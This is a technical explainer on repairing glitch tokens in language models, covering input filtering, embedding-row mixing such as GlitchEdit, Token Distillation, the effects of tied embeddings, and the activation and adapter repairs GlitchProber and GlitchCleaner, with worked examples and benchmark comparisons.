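According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, the token that marks the start of a text was clearly present in the training data of Jamba, a model from AI21, yet its probability never rose above about 10⁻⁸ in the paper's test prompts. Under the softmax formula, a probability of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a score about 18 below that of a token the model is almost certain to write. The paper suggests that hidden states contain a constant component that combines with the output rows of such tokens to produce very low scores. Changing a token's input row does not remove this suppression.

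A model with a useless output row for "fortawesome" can sometimes still write the string by producing "fort" and "awesome" as separate tokens. A repetition test that compares only the bytes will pass this output, so a pass after repair doesn't prove that the output row works.

Methods that add new tokens treat input and output embeddings separately for the same reason. Dobler and colleagues learn a new token's input row by comparing the token with the original tokens it replaces. They can't learn an output row this way, because the original model never generated the new token, so there is no example to learn from. They point out that a token can remain input-only.

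Kaplan and colleagues instead built separate input and output rows for new tokens from the model's hidden states for words it could already represent. On Wikipedia text, the model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.2% to 51.9%, so it could evidently process the new tokens as input. It used them less readily in its output. Where a new token was the correct next one, the model predicted it 17.1% of the time, and predicted either it or the first piece of the word's old tokenisation 28.4% of the time. In about two-fifths of these correct predictions, the model still used the old first piece.

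Tied embeddings create the opposite problem, because any change to the input row also changes the output row. If someone repairs a token by copying the row of " duck" into it, the two tokens get identical scores in every context. Where " duck" used to have a probability of 80%, each token now has 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%, and the model may write the repaired token in a sentence about ducks. A real repair would rarely copy a row exactly, but a token whose row moves close to another token's row takes probability from it in the same way.

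### Refusing, deleting or rewriting the text

A developer could use the list without changing the model, by screening what users type. *Fishing for Magikarp* mentions sanitizing inputs as one way to protect a deployed model. This can work for control markers and junk strings that no user needs, but it works less well for names and code, where the exact characters matter.

Refusing a request that contains a glitch token avoids wrong answers but also loses correct ones. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three practical tasks without any repair. The models gave a relevant answer to 43.7% of questions about an entity whose name contained the token, copied 39.5% of sentences exactly, and used 52.6% of code identifiers correctly. They failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. Some of these failures would probably occur with ordinary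 tokens too, since any error in a copied sentence counts as a failure.

Refusing to answer the entity questions prevents 56.3 irrelevant answers in every hundred but also loses 43.7 relevant ones. Refusal is worthwhile if the harm from an irrelevant answer is at least 0.78 times the benefit of a relevant one. This may well be true for a medical database but not for casual questions.

Refusing requests that contain a glitch token is harder to justify when the token is incidental to the question. Tang and colleagues searched four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming for glitch tokens. Across ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained at least one, rising to 7.6% in the programming benchmark. In the 489 of these cases where they had a replacement for the token, the unrepaired models already answered 66.1% correctly. A filter that refused every such request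 would therefore mostly block questions that the model could answer.

Deleting the token changes the request. "How do I install fortawesome?" becomes "How do I install ?", and the model has to guess or ask. The result can also be a valid name for something else. If a MongoDB database has a field called "fortawesome_id", deletion leaves "_id", the name of the primary key. A query using that name would run without an error but search the wrong field. In code, deleting part of an identifier can break the program or give two variables the same name. Deleting a token that holds only part of a character leaves stray bytes that are not valid text.

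Rewriting the text is less disruptive, and in conversation it may be enough. When a space is added to make "fort awesome", the model answers correctly about the icon library. But the same space breaks an installation command, because the package's published name contains "@fortawesome" as one word. Automatic spelling correction is no safer, since it would turn " includ" into " include". That helps if the user made a typing error, but it removes the misspelling if the user asked the model to find it. Tang and colleagues rule out all such edits in their repair, including deleted characters and inserted spaces, and keep the original token when no available replacement preserves the text exactly.

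Changing characters can also make a word harder for the model to recognize. When Kaplan and colleagues split a word into pieces without altering its letters, they recovered the original word more than 80% of the time at the best layer. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a single character, the figure was about 40%.

A placeholder avoids some of these losses. A program can replace "fortawesome" with a neutral label such as "NAME1" before the text reaches the model, then put the original back into the answer. This suits tasks that only move the string, such as filling in a form or copying a database key. But the model never receives the name, so it can't spell it, compare it with a similar one or explain what it refers to.

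## Rewriting the embedding of a glitch token

A developer can repair a glitch token by overwriting its embedding row, although the right values are difficult to find. The user's text, the tokenizer and the model's layers stay as they are. The token keeps its ID, which now selects the new vector. The edited model runs no slower, because looking up the new row takes as long as looking up the old one.

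### Mixing in the rows of normal tokens

Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. Without any training, it rewrites a glitch token's embedding using values from normal neighbouring tokens, then checks whether the model behaves properly. Tang and colleagues later reran GlitchEdit as a baseline for *GlitchPatch*. The settings below come from the rerun, and the original may differ in detail. The rerun is not an independent replication, since five of the six people behind *GlitchPatch* had also worked on GlitchEdit.

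For each glitch token, the search goes as follows:

1. Pick between one and ten neighbours that the model handles normally.
2. Mix their rows with the glitch token's own row, using a weight α that runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
3. Put the mixed row into the embedding matrix and test the model's behaviour.
4. Keep the edit if the model passes. If no mix passes, keep the original row, so the token stays broken.

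If all the neighbours count equally, the new row is

e′ = (1 − α) e + α m

where *e* is the old row and *m* is the average of the neighbours' rows. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old row remains. Ten possible numbers of neighbours and ten non-zero weights allow up to 100 different edits per token. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues do not specify whether α is the neighbours' share or the old row's share, but the search covers the whole range, so it tries the same mixes either way.

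They also do not specify how GlitchEdit picks the neighbours or which prompts it uses to test whether an edit passes. These two choices largely determine what the method can achieve.

### A small example

In the earlier hypothetical model, whose embedding rows have only two numbers, rows near (0.8, 0.6) represent water birds. The layers can process a row as "fortawesome" only if it is within 10 degrees of the direction (0, −1). The token's actual row has shrunk to (0.001, 0.001), and the row of a second glitch token, "cloneembedreportprint", has shrunk to (0.002, −0.001).

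Both tokens have the same two normal neighbours, " duck" at (0.8, 0.6) and " heron" at (0.6, 0.8), whose average is (0.7, 0.7). With α = 0.9, each new row is one tenth of the old row plus nine tenths of that average:

| Token | Old row | New row |
|---|---|---|
| "fortawesome" | (0.001, 0.001) | (0.6301, 0.6301) |
| "cloneembedreportprint" | (0.002, −0.001) | (0.6302, 0.6299) |

Both new rows have a length of about 0.89, close to the normal length of 1. The model may stop producing nonsense, because it now receives the kind of vector it was trained on. But it treats both tokens as water birds, because nothing in the mix encodes the letters of either string.

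The two tokens' rows have also become almost the same. They pointed 72 degrees apart before the rewrite and are now about a hundredth of a degree apart. In general, when two tokens share their neighbours and the weight α, mixing multiplies the difference between their rows by 1 − α. At α = 1 the rows are identical, so the layers cannot distinguish the tokens.

No other setting would repair "fortawesome" here. Its old row and both neighbours have a positive second number, so every mix of them does too, but the correct direction has a negative one. Mixing could work if the neighbours happened to lie on either side of the correct direction. For example, if they were at (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.28, −0.96), the new row would be (0.0001, −0.8639), which points almost exactly the right way, although each neighbour alone is 16 degrees off.

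### Which tokens have useful neighbours

A token that got some training may well have informative neighbours. For example, the embedding row for " includ" could plausibly lie near those for " include" and " including".

A token that never appeared in training is harder to repair. In an untied model, its row has shrunk almost to zero, so its distance from any normal row is roughly the normal row's length. Its nearest neighbours are then the shortest normal rows in the table, whatever the token spells, and every shrunken token gets the same ones. Comparing angles avoids this problem but creates another, because weight decay shortens a row without changing its direction, so the row still points in its random initial direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 106,230 normal tokens and 4,096 numbers per row. If the normal rows pointed evenly in all directions, the one closest in angle to a random row would typically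 be about 86 degrees away, which is nearly perpendicular.

In tied models, untrained rows point in similar directions, so they tend to have the same normal neighbours. Li and colleagues observed that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, which explains why GlitchEdit must use only normal neighbours. Otherwise, it would often mix one damaged row with others.

The acceptance test can catch some bad mixes if it requires the model to repeat the token's string. If two tokens have identical embedding rows, the model receives the same vectors for both and, with greedy decoding, gives the same answer, so at most one of them can pass. An edit that exactly copies a single neighbour's row also fails, because the model repeats the neighbour's string. A test that checked only whether the answer was safe or fluent would miss both errors.

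### What GlitchEdit achieved

In their own evaluation, Tang and colleagues found that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87% across the models they tested, while overall performance held up. This rate does not measure whether a model reads the token correctly, since a model can decline a harmful request without understanding every string in it. The later comparison suggests that a method that repairs more tokens does not necessarily make outputs safer. Tang and colleagues found that GlitchEdit repaired 58.4% of glitch tokens and left 8.8% of outputs unsafe, while GlitchCleaner, the trained adapter from Fan and colleagues, repaired more tokens but left more outputs unsafe.

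Still, the repair rate is higher than the example above suggests. Even when Tang and colleagues counted only repetition, GlitchEdit repaired 56.1% of the failing tokens, and a model is very unlikely to reproduce an unusual string by chance. The most likely explanation is that many glitch tokens had some training, so their rows still contain part of the spelling, and moderate mixing moves them into a region that the layers can process. If so, the successful edits should mostly have low values of α, and the near-zero rows should mostly stay broken. *GlitchPatch* does not break the results down this way.

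Trying up to 100 edits per token also means that one could pass by luck, especially on the length task, where the answer is a small number. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass for 63% of tokens. This figure overstates the risk because real edits are too similar to be independent. Scoring the accepted edits on new prompts would remove most of the problem, but Tang and colleagues do not specify whether GlitchEdit used different prompts for accepting edits and scoring them.

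### Resetting rows to the mean

A cruder edit sets every untrained row to the average of all the trained rows. Some developers do this before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. This is equivalent to using the mixing formula with all the trained tokens as the neighbourhood and α set to 1.

Resetting the embeddings of glitch tokens to the mean does not repair them by itself, because all the reset tokens get the same row and the model cannot tell them apart. The reset makes more sense as preparation for fine-tuning. It gives the layers an ordinary vector to start from, and training can then make each row distinct, but only for tokens that occur in the new data. A marker that opens every user's turn in a chat dataset occurs in every example, so its row soon moves away from the mean. If "fortawesome" never occurs, its input row stays where the reset put it, apart from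 any further shrinkage by weight decay.

The biomedical experiment by Dobler and colleagues suggests that a generic row is of little use. Besides the benchmark questions, they asked the eight models to define the added words and had Llama 3.3 70B judge the answers. With the random rows, 0.1% of the definitions were correct, compared with 18.6% with the average of each word's own pieces.

Further training can make up for much of the harm from poor initial embeddings. Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral-7B, whose original vocabulary splits Arabic into many small pieces, and set each new token's embedding to the average of its pieces' embeddings. The unmodified model scored 47.4 on Arabic multiple-choice questions, and the modified model scored 36.2. After a moderate amount of further training on both embedding matrices and the first and last layers, the modified model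 reached 45.4. Because the averaged embeddings already differed from one another, training had less to correct than it would after a reset to one shared mean.

### Learning a row from the token's pieces

*Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) points out that combining input embeddings does not guarantee any particular result, because every vector then passes through many non-linear attention layers. Averaging two vectors therefore does not generally average their effects. The alternative is to choose the effect first and search for a vector that produces it.

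Dobler and colleagues do this in Token Distillation. They let the model read a text with the word split into its original pieces, then look for a single embedding that has the same effect on the rest of the text. For "fortawesome", the two versions might be:

- "We", " use", " fort", "awesome", " icons"
- "We", " use", " fortawesome", " icons"

The word " icons" is the fifth token in the first version and the fourth in the second. The method compares the model's hidden states for " icons" in the two versions and adjusts the new embedding to bring them closer together. With longer texts, it does this for every matching position after the glitch token. The new embedding can't affect earlier positions, because in these models a token can only draw on what precedes it.

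For one text, the quantity to minimize is

L(e) = (1 / |M|) Σ |h′(i) − h(j)|²

The sum covers the set *M* of matching positions. The vector h(j) is the hidden state at position *j* when the model reads the pieces, and h′(i) is the hidden state at position *i* when it reads the single token with embedding *e*. The method averages L over a set of short texts that contain the word. It normally uses hidden states from the last layer, and it changes only *e*.

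In the main experiments, the search started from the average of the pieces' embeddings and used at most 25 texts per word, each cut to 50 tokens. A single GPU could process 2,500 new tokens in under ten minutes. The definition test shows how much better this works than averaging:

| How the new rows were chosen | Correct definitions, eight-model average |
|---|---|
| No new tokens; the words stay in their original pieces | 95.8% |
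| Token Distillation plus a scaled-down next-token objective | 83.3% |
| Token Distillation alone | 74.4% |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 59.4% |
| Average of the pieces' embeddings | 18.6% |
| Random rows around the mean | 0.1% |

Next-token prediction, the ordinary training objective, adjusts the new row so that the model better predicts the words in each text. A few short texts provide much less information than a full set of target hidden states. Token Distillation averages 74.4% across eight models, including one on which it failed and scored zero, and 85% across the other seven.

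In French, four models scored 73.2 on average with the original pieces, 72.9 after Token Distillation and 61.5 with averaged rows. Token Distillation did less well on longer phrases. When Dobler and colleagues turned expressions such as "spill the beans" and the names of people and places into single tokens, it produced correct definitions for 64.6% of them, while the original pieces did so for 90.0% and averaged rows for 6.7%.

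The form of the objective seems to matter little. Matching the model's predicted probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, scored 64.5 on the biomedical benchmarks, against 64.6 for matching hidden states. Targets from early layers, such as the fourth, also worked well in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which fits the evidence that models combine the pieces of a word in the first few layers.

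The result depends on which rows of the embedding table training updates. When Dobler and colleagues used next-token prediction to update the whole table instead of only the new rows, the share of correct definitions fell from 59.4% to 33.3% because the original embeddings deteriorated.

### Would it work for glitch tokens?

Dobler and colleagues built Token Distillation to add vocabulary and did not test it on glitch tokens, but it is reasonable to infer that it could repair them. It would address the main weakness of neighbour mixing because it derives the target from the token's string. The strings "fortawesome" and "cloneembedreportprint" break into different pieces, so they would get different targets even if their damaged embeddings were identical.

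The one change a developer would need to make is to force a split into normal tokens for the first version of each text, because the original tokenizer splits a new word into pieces but turns a glitch token into a single ID. Starting the search from the average of those pieces is probably better than starting from the damaged row. On three models, Token Distillation averaged 66.3 on the biomedical benchmarks when it started from the pieces and 64.6 when it started from random rows.

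Finding texts that contain the string could be hard, because many glitch tokens are rare. Dobler and colleagues also tried having the model write the texts itself, which lowered the benchmark average only slightly, from 64.6 to 64.3. But the models already knew those words, and a model may be unable to write sensible texts containing an obscure username.

Like any repair based on a token's parts, Token Distillation can't help with single bytes or with strings whose pieces mean nothing to the model. Dobler and colleagues found that it works less well for short fragments such as "ed" and "fer", which occur in many unrelated words. Some merge residues are such fragments.

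Some of the evidence on fragments is less discouraging. Another French test added 5,000 tokens chosen to shorten the text, including many that were not whole words, and used up to 100 texts for each token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 72.2 with the added tokens and 72.1 with its original vocabulary, while Qwen3-8B scored 81.5 and 81.7, respectively.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the learned embedding would encode the token's spelling. Tests for glitch tokens depend on the string's exact characters, whereas Dobler and colleagues tested definitions and multiple-choice questions. The hidden states after a word in a medical abstract depend mostly on the word's meaning and hardly at all on its spelling, so an embedding could match them closely and still leave the model unable to spell the word. Adding texts that repeat or spell out the string would push the search towards embeddings that retain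 the letters, and the standard glitch tests would show whether this had worked.

### When the same row also writes the token

With tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's output score. On the output side the effect of mixing is easy to calculate from the hidden state *h*:

e′ · h = (1 − α) (e · h) + α (m · h)

The new score mixes the old score and the neighbours' average score in the same proportions in every context. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* uses this difference between the input and output sides by optimizing the input embeddings but setting the initial output rows with a simple rule.

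Suppose a tied model gives " duck" an 80% probability of coming next. In this invented example, " duck" has a score of 10, " heron" a score of 8, and the glitch token a score of −10, so the model would practically never write the glitch token here. If a developer replaces the glitch token's row with the average of the rows for " duck" and " heron", its score becomes 9. Under softmax, its probability rises to 23% and that of " duck" falls to 62%. With α = 0.9, the new row keeps a tenth of the old one, so the glitch token's score is only 7.1 and its probability 4%. Keeping part of the old row limits the rise in probability because, in a tied model, that row mainly encodes that the token should not come next.

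Resetting the embedding to the mean carries less of this risk. The token's score is then the average over all trained tokens, and because softmax exponentiates scores, a token with an average score never gets more than an equal share of the probability, which is 0.001% with 100,000 trained tokens. But the model is just as unlikely to write the token when it is the right one.

A learned row can fail more severely if it grows too long. Token Distillation scored zero on definitions in Llama 3.2 3B, which has tied embeddings. The objective does not limit the length of the new row, and one row became extremely long. Longer rows produce larger output scores, so the model wrote that token constantly. The instruction-tuned version of the same model also has tied embeddings, but it got 83.0% of definitions right.

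Adding a scaled-down next-token objective brought the broken model up to 79.5%, because this objective penalizes the model for predicting the new token where it doesn't belong. The failure had barely shown on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model scored 56.2 before the fix and 57.9 after it. A repair to a tied model therefore needs a test of free-form generation.

Regression rates can miss this kind of damage too. Tang and colleagues kept tied embeddings tied when they ran GlitchEdit, and suggest that the edits could harm normal tokens by changing output scores. Across all ten models, only 182 previously normal tokens failed after the edits. The failure rates were 0.01% and 0.02% in the two Gemma models, whose family ties its embeddings, and the same in two untied models, Llama 3.1 8B (0.01%) and Mistral-7B (0.02%). Tying therefore doesn't seem to explain these failures. In an untied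 model, an edited input row can affect a normal token's test only if the edited token appears in the prompt or in the model's answer.

The test also had the model write its most probable token every time. In the example above, " duck" is still the most probable word at 62%, so the model would pass. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would write the glitch token almost a quarter of the time.

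A developer can avoid the conflict by giving the model a separate output matrix, copied from the shared one before any edits. For Llama 3.2 3B, which has 128,256 tokens and 3,072 numbers per row, this adds about 394 million parameters, roughly 12% of the model's size. Storing only the repaired rows and using them only for input takes far less memory, but the inference software then has to look up the repaired tokens in a second table.

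## Correcting activations and training adapters

A developer can leave a glitch token's embedding as it is and change how later layers process it. GlitchProber, which also detects glitch tokens, adjusts some of the model's activations when the model processes one. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on when the prompt contains a glitch token. Both repairs act on the gated MLP, a part of each layer.

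### The gated MLP

Shazeer added a gate to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The version that uses the Swish function, SwiGLU, became standard, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, Llama and Qwen among the model families that use it. For an input vector *x*, it calculates

g = Swish(x W₁)

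d = x W₂

output = (g ⊙ d) W₃

Here Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The three weight matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). The two repair papers call *g* the MLP gate and *d* the MLP data.

In Llama-2-7b, *g* and *d* each contain 11,008 numbers per layer, one for each neuron. The gate controls how much of a neuron's data value gets through. Suppose the data value is 3. If the gate's input is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the neuron passes on about 5.3. If the gate's input is −4, Swish turns it into −0.07 and the neuron passes on only about −0.2.

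### GlitchProber: shifting neurons back to their usual range

GlitchProber uses neurons that behave the same way for almost every normal token. If a glitch token makes such a neuron behave differently, GlitchProber pushes it back towards its normal behaviour. In Llama-2-7b-chat, it makes these corrections in layers 19 to 28, close to where the activations of glitch and normal tokens differ most. It changes the gate and data values but leaves the attention patterns alone because Zhang and colleagues expected that changing them would disrupt the relations between tokens.

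A page titled *possible interpretability* on the GlitchHunter project's website compares a normal token with a glitch token in these layers. When Llama-2-7b-chat has to repeat the normal token "Rec", the probabilities of "Rec" and related tokens jump at layer 20. There is no such jump for the glitch token. This is only one pair of tokens, but it suggests that the model selects the string to copy at around layer 20.

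The repair works as follows:

1. Take a random 10% of the normal tokens and record their gate and data values in the chosen layers.
2. Label a neuron "on" if its value is above 1 for more than 99% of these tokens, and "off" if its value is 1 or less for all of them.
3. Compare glitch tokens with normal tokens on these neurons, and calculate two correction factors, β and α.
4. When the model processes a listed glitch token, add β to the value of every "on" neuron and divide the value of every "off" neuron by α. The later layers then continue from the corrected values.

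If a(i) is the value of neuron *i*, the factors are

β = k₁ · mean[a_normal(i) − a_glitch(i)] + b₁, over the "on" neurons

α = k₂ · mean[a_glitch(i) / a_normal(i)] + b₂, over the "off" neurons

The method keeps both factors within a set range, and the constants k₁, b₁, k₂ and b₂ depend on the model.

Suppose the "on" neurons average 2.4 for normal tokens and 0.9 for glitch tokens, while an "off" neuron is typically 0.2 for normal tokens and 0.8 for glitch tokens. With both *k*s at 1 and both *b*s at 0, β is 1.5 and α is 4. If a glitch token has an "on" value of 0.7 and an "off" value of 0.6, the correction changes them to 2.2 and 0.15, which are close to normal.

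For another glitch token, an "on" neuron might already have a value of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues say the correction is for neurons whose activation is too low, but their pseudocode adds β to every "on" neuron, so this one would rise to 4.0 and overshoot. The α formula divides by an "off" neuron's normal value, which can be close to zero. This gives a huge ratio, which may be why the method has to limit α. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the linear calculation of the two factors untenable and recommend further work on it.

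### What a uniform correction can restore

The pseudocode applies the same β and α to all glitch tokens, so the correction contains no information about any particular string. It also skips the neurons that would be most useful for telling tokens apart. For example, a neuron whose value is above 1 for half of the normal tokens and below 1 for the rest is neither "on" nor "off", so the repair doesn't change it.

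The correction can still help if the layer already has information about the string, because opening a gate lets that information through. Suppose two glitch tokens produce data values of 1 and 3 in the same neuron, but the gate is at 0, so the neuron outputs 0 for both. If the repair raises the gate to 1.5, the outputs become 1.5 and 4.5, and later layers can tell the tokens apart. If both tokens had produced the same data value, no gate setting would separate them.

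Zhang and colleagues compared GlitchProber with a simpler rule that changes the same neurons but always uses β = 1.5 and α = 4. This comparison makes the reported repair rates easier to interpret.

| Model | GlitchProber | Same neurons, fixed β and α |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 62.58% | 59.22% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 53.26% | 41.83% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 48.77% | 35.28% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 48.11% | 34.68% |
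| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 37.60% | 12.92% |
| Average | 50.06% | 36.79% |

In Llama 2, the fixed values do almost as well as the calculated ones. Mistral is more sensitive to the size of the shift, and the calculated values repair nearly three times as many tokens as the fixed ones. Neither rule adds information about the individual token, so the model must already have had usable information about the tokens they repair.

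Some of those tokens may hardly have needed repair. If both groups marked answers the same way, at least 1,453 of the 6,425 tokens in Llama-2-7b-chat that failed Zhang and colleagues' plain request must have passed Fan and colleagues' more helpful prompt. GlitchProber repaired 4,021 tokens in this model, so a better prompt could have fixed up to 36% of them.

The 50.06% average is also dated. It comes from small models released in 2023 and early 2024, and Tang and colleagues measured 24.6% when they re-ran the method on ten mostly newer models.

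### GlitchCleaner: a trained branch with a switch

GlitchCleaner learns its correction from examples instead of calculating it from averages. Fan and colleagues argue that different kinds of glitch token may need different changes, and that training can find those changes without anyone setting thresholds for individual neurons.

The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model by training a small number of extra parameters. It leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*:

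W′ = W + λ (s / r) A B

The rank *r* sets how thin the matrices are, *s* is a scaling factor, and λ is a switch with the value 0 or 1. Fan and colleagues set both *r* and *s* to 4, so s / r is 1. When the switch is on, an input *x* gives

x W′ = x W + (x A) B

The added branch condenses *x* to four numbers and then turns those four numbers into an adjustment for every neuron.

This makes the branches very small. In Llama-2-7b, *x* has 4,096 numbers and the MLP has 11,008 neurons, so each gate or data projection contains about 45 million parameters. The branch added to each projection has 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 parameters. Fan and colleagues add branches to both projections in layers 19 to 28, the same layers that GlitchProber uses. The 20 branches have about 1.2 million parameters in total, or 0.018% of the model, which is below the paper's stated limit of 0.1%.

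The full procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model to repeat each token that remains after the usual filtering, and put the failures on a list *G*.
2. Add branches to the gate and data projections of the chosen layers.
3. Set λ to 1 and train only the branches, using the repetition prompts for the tokens in *G* paired with the correct answers.
4. In use, tokenize each prompt and compare its token IDs with *G*. If any ID is on the list, set λ to 1 for the whole answer. Otherwise set it to 0.

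The switch is a lookup in a stored list, so a glitch token that the detector missed doesn't turn the branches on.

Fan and colleagues tested GlitchCleaner on the same five models as Zhang and colleagues:

| Model | Glitch tokens | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 2,539 | 2,407 | 94.80% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 5,985 | 5,547 | 92.68% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 27,686 | 24,582 | 88.79% |
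| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4,743 | 4,210 | 88.76% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 29,831 | 20,697 | 69.38% |
| Average | | | 86.88% |

The average gives each model equal weight. Across all 70,784 tokens, GlitchCleaner repaired 81.2%. Two-thirds of the tokens it failed to repair were in Gemma, which has the most glitch tokens and the fewest parameters of the five models.

On three newer models, the repair rates were 93.73% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, 95.09% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 98.44% for Qwen3-8B. Fan and colleagues link these good results to better training data, which leaves fewer glitch tokens to repair. The number of glitch tokens in Mistral fell from 2,539 in version 0.1 to 1,020 in version 0.3, but the repair rate was about one percentage point lower in the newer version.

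Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner beats GlitchProber by more than 30 percentage points, but they did not compare the two directly. They took GlitchProber's rates from the earlier paper and applied them to their own token counts. For Llama 2, they multiplied 62.58% by 4,743 to get 2,968 repaired tokens, although Zhang and colleagues had measured that rate on a different set of 6,425 tokens with a less helpful prompt. The ranking still seems sound, since Tang and colleagues ran both repairs on the same tokens and also found GlitchCleaner far ahead, at 70.7%.

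### Learning the string or memorizing the answer

According to the main text of the GlitchCleaner paper, Fan and colleagues train on the listed glitch tokens, in the same prompt used to identify them. They then score the repair on those same tokens. The main text describes no held-out tokens or prompts, so the 86.88% is best read as accuracy on the training task.

The branches are large enough to memorize the answers. Specifying one entry in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes about 15 bits, so the answers for all 4,743 glitch tokens in Llama 2 amount to about 71,000 bits, and the branches have 1.2 million trainable parameters. Even so, 533 of the tokens still failed after training.

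The results do show that the repaired tokens are distinguishable when they reach the branches. Tokens with identical values at layer 19 would get identical answers, so the 4,210 repaired tokens in Llama 2 must have at least slightly different values there. This rules out the worst case, in which the embeddings have shrunk so much that the first layers produce the same values for different tokens.

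Two tokens can be distinguishable even if the model has learned nothing about either string. An embedding row that has kept its random starting values differs from every other row but contains no information about the letters in "fortawesome". A branch could learn to output "fortawesome" whenever it receives that random pattern, without representing anything about the string itself.

Holding out different things would answer different questions:

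- **Held-out tokens.** Train the branches on 80% of the glitch tokens and test them on the other 20%. If the branches could repair tokens they had never seen, the embeddings would have to contain part of the string already. If they failed on all of them, the original result would be mostly memorization.
- **Held-out prompts.** Train on one wording and test on another, or ask the model to copy a whole sentence that contains the token. This matters more in practice, because a developer can train on every known glitch token but cannot predict every request.
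- **Held-out tasks.** Train on repetition and ask what the word means. A model that can copy "fortawesome" may still describe a game about building forts.

Memorization can be useful in a repair. A developer has a fixed list of tokens and wants each of them to work, so training on all of them is reasonable. But a memorized answer to "repeat this string" may not help a user who asks how to install the package with that name.

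Fan and colleagues also built training sets for spelling and length. GlitchCleaner then repaired 94.43% of the spelling failures and 92.45% of the length failures in Llama 2. The branches can therefore learn three kinds of task, but because each task had its own training data, these results do not show that learning one helps with another. Length is also the easiest of the three to get right without knowing the string.

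### When the branches are on

Fan and colleagues call the method lossless. With λ at 0, the formula reduces to W′ = W, so the model does exactly the same calculation as before. This is guaranteed for every prompt that contains no listed token.

When λ is 1, the branches change the MLP at every position, including those of normal tokens. If a user pastes in a long report that mentions "fortawesome" once, the branches stay on while the model processes the whole report and generates its answer. The branches were trained on short requests to repeat, spell or measure a string, so their training did not include summarizing a report.

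Longer prompts are more likely to turn the branches on. Suppose one in every 10,000 tokens of ordinary text is on the list, and these tokens occur at random. The chance that a prompt contains at least one is 2% at 200 tokens and 63% at 10,000. In a chat, each new prompt normally includes the earlier messages, so a single listed token keeps the branches on for the rest of the conversation.

The pseudocode checks only the prompt. If the model generates a listed token in its answer, the branches stay off and the model processes that token with the damaged embedding.

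A narrower switch could turn the branches on only at the glitch token's position. Other positions would then change only through attention to that position. But this might weaken the repair, because the model generates its answer at later positions, where the branches would be off.

### Effects on other tasks

Fan and colleagues measured side effects with the standard benchmarks GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). Besides the two repairs, they tested full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights on glitch tokens paired with correct answers.

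| Benchmark and model | Original | GlitchCleaner | GlitchProber | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-7b-chat | 23.05 | 23.88 | 21.23 | 21.54 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b-it | 10.99 | 9.33 | 10.77 | 2.67 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 34.57 | 34.04 | 32.98 | 25.54 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B-Chat | 47.84 | 47.46 | 48.60 | 40.33 |
| GSM8K, Yi-6B-Chat | 40.71 | 40.49 | 11.22 | 37.22 |
| GSM8K, average | 31.43 | 31.04 | 24.96 | 25.46 |
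| MMLU, average | 50.77 | 51.06 | 48.93 | 49.03 |

GlitchCleaner barely changes either average, but all ten individual scores differ from the originals. The branches stay off unless a prompt contains a listed token, so at least one benchmark prompt must have contained one.

Gemma changed the most. On GSM8K, its correct answers fell from 145 to 123 out of 1,319. On MMLU, its score rose from 38.14% to 40.27%, a net gain of about 300 answers out of 14,042. The branches must therefore have been on for at least 2% of the MMLU questions, and probably for many more. The training would not have added knowledge, so the gain may come from a change in how Gemma chooses between the answer letters.

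The three newer models' scores also moved in both directions, with no sign of general damage. Fan and colleagues ran each model on six benchmarks, and of the 18 scores, nine rose and nine fell. The largest changes were a gain of 1.75 points for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a loss of 1.36 points for Mistral on the same test, and a loss of 1.31 points for Qwen3 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

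Llama 3.1's gain of 1.75 points on GSM8K is larger than glitch tokens in the questions would suggest. At least 23 answers changed, or 1.7% of the test, but Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in only 0.6% of GSM8K questions on average across their ten models. The two groups used different lists, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the listed token may have been in the surrounding prompt. Benchmark prompts often include a few worked examples, and one listed token in an example would turn the branches on for every question that uses that example.

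GlitchProber's poor average on GSM8K comes almost entirely from Yi-6B, which fell from 40.71 to 11.22. Without Yi, the average after correction falls only from 29.1 to 28.4. Yi also lost about nine points on MMLU, from 61.63 to 52.55. Fan and colleagues do not explain the GSM8K drop, but it means the correction changed at least 389 of the 1,319 answers. A repair that acts only on rare glitch tokens could not change that many, so either the prompts contained listed tokens very often or this implementation also corrected normal tokens.

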